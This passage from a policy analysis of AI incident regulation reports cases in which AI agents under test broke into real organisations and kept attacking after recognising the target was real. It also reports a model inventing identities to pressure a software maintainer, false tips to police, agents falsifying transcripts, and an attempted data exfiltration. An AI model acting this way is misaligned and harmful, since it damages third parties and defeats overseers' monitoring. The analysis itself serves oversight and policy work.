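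The other firms in the chain could do less. The agents also took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, and used it to reach Hugging Face. Modal could have shut down that program if it had known. A compute provider supplying the chips for OpenAI's test would have seen little sign of an attack, because an agent attacking a real company uses chips in much the same way as one solving an exercise.

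Screening requests can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found during its investigation. The company wanted commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but their safeguards blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. A duty on operators to screen requests would need to include a quick way for verified defenders to get access.

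### An evaluator with four clients

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which involved break-ins at three real organisations. All six used test environments from Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to measure their models' hacking ability. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

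In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, it published a malicious software package to a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems before the registry automatically removed it about an hour later.

Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting its review, although the earliest dated from April. The two victims it had reached had not noticed anything. The evidence was available and fairly easy to find, so the incidents had gone undetected because nobody had looked. A duty to review the records of dangerous tests within days would have added little to what Anthropic spent on the tests.

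Similar incidents then emerged at OpenAI, Meta and, last, Google. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, pointed to a misconfiguration involving Irregular. In Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Irregular says Meta's case was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and denies that it was "a sophisticated cyber action". Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, and that Irregular said it had told all the affected developers in late July.

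Constantin concludes that the incidents were mostly one supplier's failure rather than four laboratories losing control. The supplier's failure explains how the models reached the internet, but not everything they did there. In all four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and kept attacking. A newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic accepts that both it and the supplier could have checked the connections and watched the logs, and says it is handling the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

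Outside evaluators such as Irregular fit none of the usual categories. Irregular did not train the models, rent out the chips for training them, distribute their weights or offer them to the public. The AI Act gives outside evaluators no role, and California only requires large developers to explain how they use them. The previous section's sample trigger for operators would not cover Irregular either, because it applies to firms that answer outsiders' requests with a listed model. Anthropic's federal proposal comes closer to covering evaluators because it sets security requirements for third parties with privileged access to a covered model.

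A suitable trigger for the rules would be running tests in which a model without its normal safeguards may attack computers. The evaluator would have to check that the test was isolated, monitor it and tell every client immediately if something went wrong. Developers' incident reports cannot replace that last duty, since each developer knows only its own case. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected. Several large firms depended on one supplier and its mistake reached them all, a problem that a financial supervisor would recognise.

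The duty should also cover public bodies. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malware. Unlike Irregular's clients, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access.

### Disclosures since September

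*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI's later review found many more affected organisations, though OpenAI still considered the Hugging Face breach the most severe case. Some agents had bypassed security controls, while others had only posted unwanted material on websites.

On 9 October, Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude Haiku 4.5 model had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model sent it in July, during an automated exercise on randomly chosen web pages, and the website marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The harm was small, but the police could not have known that a model had written the tip, so they depended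 on Anthropic to tell them.

On the same day, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. It is unclear whether "AI companies" includes evaluators or hosts.

Sometimes nobody can notify the company running the agents because nobody knows which company it is. Transluce, a research laboratory, found that agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack Canada's national library and archives in May and June. The Associated Press reports that Transluce considered the attempts consistent with OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute them. A duty to log agents' activity would help only if investigators could match a victim's records with those of the company running the agents.

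### Cases with open-weight models and hosts

Cases involving open-weight models are harder to assign to a firm. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malicious software. AI may not explain the whole increase. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

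DeepSeek sells access to its models but also publishes their weights, so it could have closed the hackers' accounts only if they used its own service. Security companies can still find traces of an attack in the victims' systems, but by then the attacker may have succeeded.

In October, a company was testing Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on its own infrastructure when the model tried to send a small piece of test data to an outside server. Mehr News' *تلاش مدل هوش مصنوعی کوهر برای ارسال داده به سرور خارجی* reports that the test environment's security controls blocked the attempt. The operator was in control in this case, while Alibaba could not see the test and could not have intervened.

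In May 2026 Hugging Face removed a repository that impersonated OpenAI and installed software for stealing information. It had reached the top of the site's trending list before the security company HiddenLayer reported it. The program fetched its harmful part only when a user ran it, so a scan of the repository's contents could miss that part. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reports 244,000 affected users, but CipherWatch is a weak source for that figure and may be counting downloads. The case supports having hosts remove dangerous uploads after they are notified, though it did not involve a dangerous model.

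| Case | Who ran the model | Who noticed first | Who could intervene | Systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | AI Act not yet enforceable; SB 53 not yet in force |
| Breach of Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI saw warning signs; Hugging Face found the breach | OpenAI; Hugging Face on its own systems | SB 53 for the developer; AI Act doubtful for the research model |
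| Irregular's tests | Developers, with Irregular supplying the environment | Anthropic | Developers and Irregular | Developers only |
| Attacks with DeepSeek's model | DeepSeek, another operator or the hackers | Security researchers reported it | Whoever ran the model | None for an independent operator |
| Test of Qwen | The company testing it | The same company | The same company | None for that company |
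| Fake repository | No model needed | HiddenLayer | Hugging Face | None; the DSA covers notices of illegal content |

Even a covered developer may not have had to report its incident. California defines a critical safety incident mainly by deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. An incident without casualties can count if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the developer designed the test to provoke that deception.

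The Hugging Face breach might meet this definition. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of them, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that reached its graders and monitors. A regulator would have to decide whether the attempts were enough to meet the definition.

GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model, but OpenAI used the research model only internally, so the AI Act's duties may not have applied to the model that did most of the damage.

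### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The evidence from Anthropic's service would matter less if hackers could download and run equally capable models themselves. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

The lag between a closed model first reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it depends heavily on the test. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* compares several results for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology placed it about four months behind leading American systems on cyber tasks. In Anthropic's tests, it developed working attacks in 12 percent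 of attempts, against 14 percent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Irregular found a much larger difference. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

High scores can also overstate a model's ability. GLM-5.3 sometimes reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after Irregular had told it not to. Comparing published models understates the lead of companies that keep stronger models to themselves. A lag in months is also a poor guide to how many attackers can afford to run the open-weight model well.

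Suppose a closed model first becomes able to help with a certain attack in January. If open-weight models lag by four months, one will be able to do the same in May. If they lag by seven months, that happens in August. Until then, the closed model's developer can watch for the attack and suspend customers who attempt it. Afterwards, its monitoring catches only attackers who still use its service. Monitoring remains useful for the newest abilities, and the developer could use its reports to warn hosts and operators what to expect next.

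A regulator would have to act on that warning quickly. HM Treasury allows about six months to designate a critical supplier. If the lag were four months, a similar procedure for AI operators that began in January would finish after the open-weight model had arrived. Companies that needed to repair their software would also have at most those four months.

The lag could grow if developers became more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive abilities of recent models, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. China has proposed restricting exports of AI tools capable of serious attacks. These decisions support rules for developers, because a developer can remove an ability for all users before it publishes the weights. However, other companies' older models remain available, and someone may restore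 an ability that a developer removed.

### Which incidents become public

Most of the detailed cases come from a few American developers that record what their models do and have chosen to publish some of those records. Anthropic could review 141,006 runs because it had stored them. An inference operator that keeps no logs has nothing to review, and someone running a model privately has little reason to report a problem. The small number of cases involving independent operators is therefore poor evidence that such operators are safe.

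The Straits Times mentions at least 20 studies that found deception, hidden failures or attempts to avoid restrictions by agents based on Chinese models, but no evidence that the agents had independently escaped their operators' control. They may not have escaped, but an escape could also have gone unnoticed. Two of the victims in Anthropic's tests noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and nobody can notify victims if the model's operator is not monitoring it.

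The same bias makes developers look better at detection than they are, because their reports leave out the incidents they miss. Even the outside investigation at OpenAI depended on the company's cooperation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days there, received more than a thousand complete transcripts and took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings. They also acknowledge that, when drafting the report and agreeing redactions, they considered whether it might discourage other developers from inviting investigators.
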